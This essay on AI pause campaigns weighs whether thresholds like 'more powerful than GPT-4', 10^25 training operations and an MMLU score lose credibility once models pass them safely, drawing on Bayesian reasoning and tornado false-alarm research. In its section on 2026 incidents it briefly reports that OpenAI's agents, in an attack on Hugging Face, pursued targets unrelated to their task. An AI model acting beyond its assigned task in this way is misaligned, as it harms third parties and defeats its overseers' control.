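*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) called for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 but didn't say how to measure power. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) counted a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took more than 10^25 operations to train, or was expected to outperform GPT-4. GPT-4 itself took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, so it exceeded the limit PauseAI set for models more powerful than GPT-4.

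By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) had replaced the GPT-4 comparison with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects. GPT-4 itself had scored roughly that. According to Thompson's *Mapping IQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE*, OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 92.3% five months earlier. Both versions of PauseAI's proposal also suggested that an international agency approve training runs above a certain size, such as a billion parameters. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. A critic pointed out that he could train a billion-parameter model himself. A supporter replied that the website was probably out of date and that he didn't object to pausing too early. PauseAI's main slogan includes no number, but people who read further would find these limits.

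| Limit | Who proposed it | When a model passed it |
|---|---|---|
| More powerful than GPT-4 | Signatories of the 2023 letter | Within about a year |
| 10^25 operations | PauseAI, October 2024; Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
| 86% on MMLU | PauseAI, February 2025 | o1-preview or an earlier model, by September 2024 |
| 10^26 operations, for compulsory testing | Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2025 | Grok-3, February 2025 |

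The letter's limit was the only one that companies had not already reached when it was proposed. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models that took at least 10^25 operations to train, and 22 more that it could not confidently rule out. The list stops around the middle of 2025, so the number must now be higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

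A limit ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, would also soon be passed. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with a plausible range from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Each one that does no great harm gives opponents another example of a limit passed without disaster.

### What a safe outcome proves

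Defenders of the 2023 letter can fairly say that it didn't predict a disaster. Its signatories claimed that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control" the systems companies were building, and they wanted developers to show that new ones were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. They compared the proposed pause to the halts on human cloning and on gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous. Passing a proposed limit without disaster doesn't prove that the limit was unnecessary, just as getting home after running a red light doesn't prove that running it was safe.

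A safe outcome is still some evidence against the danger. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that every model above the limit has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and that none of them has any chance. Each model has a 95% chance of a safe outcome in the dangerous case and a 100% chance in the harmless one. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the probability he assigns to the dangerous case after *n* safe models should be 0.95^n / (0.95^n + 1). The table also gives the result for danger levels of 1% and 50% per model.

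| Safe models so far | Belief if the feared danger is 1% per model | 5% per model | 50% per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 48.7% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 47.5% | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| 33 | 41.8% | 15.5% | Almost 0% |

An official who stops worrying after one safe model is therefore overreacting, unless the campaigners had told him that disaster was likely. After 33 safe models, about as many as Epoch lists, he should worry much less about a 5% danger. But he would still put the chance that the next model causes a disaster at about 1 in 130 (a 15.5% chance that the danger is real, times 5%), and few people would accept that risk of a disaster on the scale campaigners have in mind.

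The example treats every model as an equal and independent test, but models get stronger, and companies learn from earlier ones. If the danger begins only when models can outwit their makers, dozens of safe models below that level are weak evidence about the first one above it. Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast concerns superintelligence, which nobody has built, so today's models haven't tested it. But if the danger begins far beyond GPT-4, a limit at GPT-4 was too early, and an official can accept everything an advocate says about superintelligence while doubting her timing. She can answer that the reason to stop in 2023 was that nobody knew where the danger began.

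Officials may also mistake a campaigner's precaution for a forecast. PauseAI dropped the word "temporary" from its public statement because some people thought it implied a prediction. The 2023 letter was easy to misread this way because it asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and then called for a halt starting with the next model.

### What tornado warnings show

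The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book on false alarms, *Cry Wolf*, describes experiments in which he threatened volunteers with an electric shock and then called it off. A second threat frightened them less. In later laboratory experiments with alarm systems, most participants ignored many alarms when half or fewer were genuine. The effect was much smaller when they could check whether an alarm was genuine.

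American tornado warnings offer a test outside the laboratory, because about three in four are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that, from 1986 onwards, tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the country where false alarms had been more common, after allowing for the strength of the storm and the length of the warning. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) put that increase at 29% to 40%.

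Casualty records don't show whether people ignored a warning, so Trainor and colleagues interviewed residents within a month of a tornado warning. A county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted whether residents took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. This is puzzling if false alarms change behaviour by making people distrust warnings, since residents didn't seem to know how many there had been. Many also had their own definitions of a false alarm.

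A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, whose counties had an average false-alarm ratio of about 88%. Neither that ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. Lim and colleagues also describe earlier studies on both sides, including one in which fewer false alarms did not significantly improve people's response to winter weather warnings. The cry-wolf effect seems real in the laboratory but uncertain outside it, even when most warnings are false.

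This should reassure ban advocates only a little, because a tornado warning sends people to a basement for a few minutes, while a pause could make a company lose its lead over competitors. Residents may misjudge how often tornado warnings are false because the National Weather Service doesn't tell the public afterwards when one was. Nobody campaigns against tornado warnings, but AI companies and their allies have good reason to keep reminding legislators of the 2023 letter.

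The two kinds of warning also make different claims. A tornado warning means that a tornado has formed or is about to, and within an hour or so everyone can see whether it struck. The 2023 letter was closer to a tornado watch, which means only that conditions are dangerous. One quiet afternoon after a watch doesn't make it a failed forecast, but after a dozen, people would wonder how forecasters decide when to issue one.

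### The cost of asking for too little

Forecasters who issue fewer warnings raise fewer false alarms but miss more storms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that American forecasters had become no more skilful but were using "a higher threshold for warning", so they issued fewer false alarms, missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Lim and colleagues cite research in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service and their intention to respond to the next warning.

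An advocate who asks for audits because a ban would sound alarmist is raising her threshold in the same way. She makes fewer claims that could later look wrong, but she doesn't judge the danger any better. If an audited model causes a disaster, officials will ask why she told them that audits were enough. California's incident-reporting law has already had a small failure of this kind, since it didn't cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Nobody seems to have blamed the law's supporters, probably because the damage was slight.

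An advocate who asks for audits rather than a ban can best protect her credibility by telling officials how large she thinks the danger is. If disaster comes, they can blame her for a weak proposal but not for hiding what she believed. If she keeps quiet about the danger, she risks losing her credibility all at once after the harm, whereas a ban advocate risks losing it gradually as each safe model appears.

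### Whether the incidents of 2026 restored credit

The attack on Hugging Face supports part of what the 2023 signatories said. OpenAI's agents pursued targets that had nothing to do with their task, more than three years after the letter claimed that nobody could reliably control such systems. If an incident like this is three times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, the official in the Bayesian example should raise his estimate from 15.5% to about 36%, which is still below where he started. The attack is much weaker evidence for the limit at GPT-4, because the models involved were far beyond it.

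Calls for a ban have gained credibility since July 2026, as the bills in Congress and the British Parliament show. Dozens of safe models had already exceeded 10^25 operations, but Sanders and Casar still found that limit credible enough to use for their pause.

There is less evidence that the campaigners gained, since few of the people who changed position credit them. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), PauseAI wrote that a typical legislator's colleagues would rather wait and see "who ends up looking foolish". Its largest protest had drawn 300 people. That account covers roughly the first half of the year, so it is a poor guide to what happened after the attack.

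The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence has about 134,000 signatures, more than four times as many as its 2023 letter. But people could sign it for months before the attack, and many may have found a ban on superintelligence more reasonable than a halt to training models beyond GPT-4. Without a survey of how much officials trusted these groups before and after July, it is hard to conclude more than that the incidents helped their cause.

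### Demands that can be wrong at less cost

A campaign loses less credibility when it ties its demand to evidence. *Coordinated Pausing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a test finds one. Versions of the scheme range from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to test and stop. If no model fails, companies carry on and nobody has called for a halt that proved unnecessary. But the scheme depends on tests that find the danger in time, and PauseAI warns against relying entirely on such tests. Companies that agree to pause together may also break antitrust law.

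A campaign can also propose giving inspectors discretion instead of relying on a single limit. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft international agreement describes two thresholds. Above the higher one, training would be illegal. Between the two, developers would have to report their code, data and planned computing, and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who could pause the run if they found something alarming. If the lower threshold were set too low, a developer would face paperwork and delay rather than lose the whole model.

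Adjustable thresholds are hard to design because there are good reasons both to raise and to lower them. Epoch's researchers conclude that regulators must either raise a computing threshold over time or cope with a large number of models. But better techniques let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold permits more dangerous systems over time. One supporter of conditional pauses assumed that the resources needed for a catastrophe fall about threefold each year. On that assumption, a limit of 10^25 operations would have to drop to about 10^23 after four years to give the same protection. Industry would press a regulator free to adjust the threshold to raise it instead, so a campaign should say in advance what would justify a change in either direction.

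Companies embarrassed supporters of the GPT-4 limit by passing it without disaster. The *Statement on Superintelligence* avoids this problem because companies can't do the same with its limit next month. But if a company did pass that limit and the signatories were right about the danger, there might be no time to act on their warning.

Campaigners say much less about when they would withdraw a demand than about when a ban should end. Neither the *Statement on Superintelligence* nor PauseAI's proposal names a result that would show the demand was unnecessary or too early. An advocate could promise to raise her limit if 20 more models exceeded it and independent testers found no dangerous capability in any of them. She could also state her estimate of the risk with her demand. In an experiment with a forecasting game, firm advice to act became less persuasive after false alarms because it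 had sounded too certain. Forecasts that combined advice with a probability had most of the benefits of both.

Such promises would be hardest for a mass movement to make. PauseAI calls the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and says it would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged. But it also argues that a movement needs one clear demand, and Leicht expects members to treat any change as betrayal.
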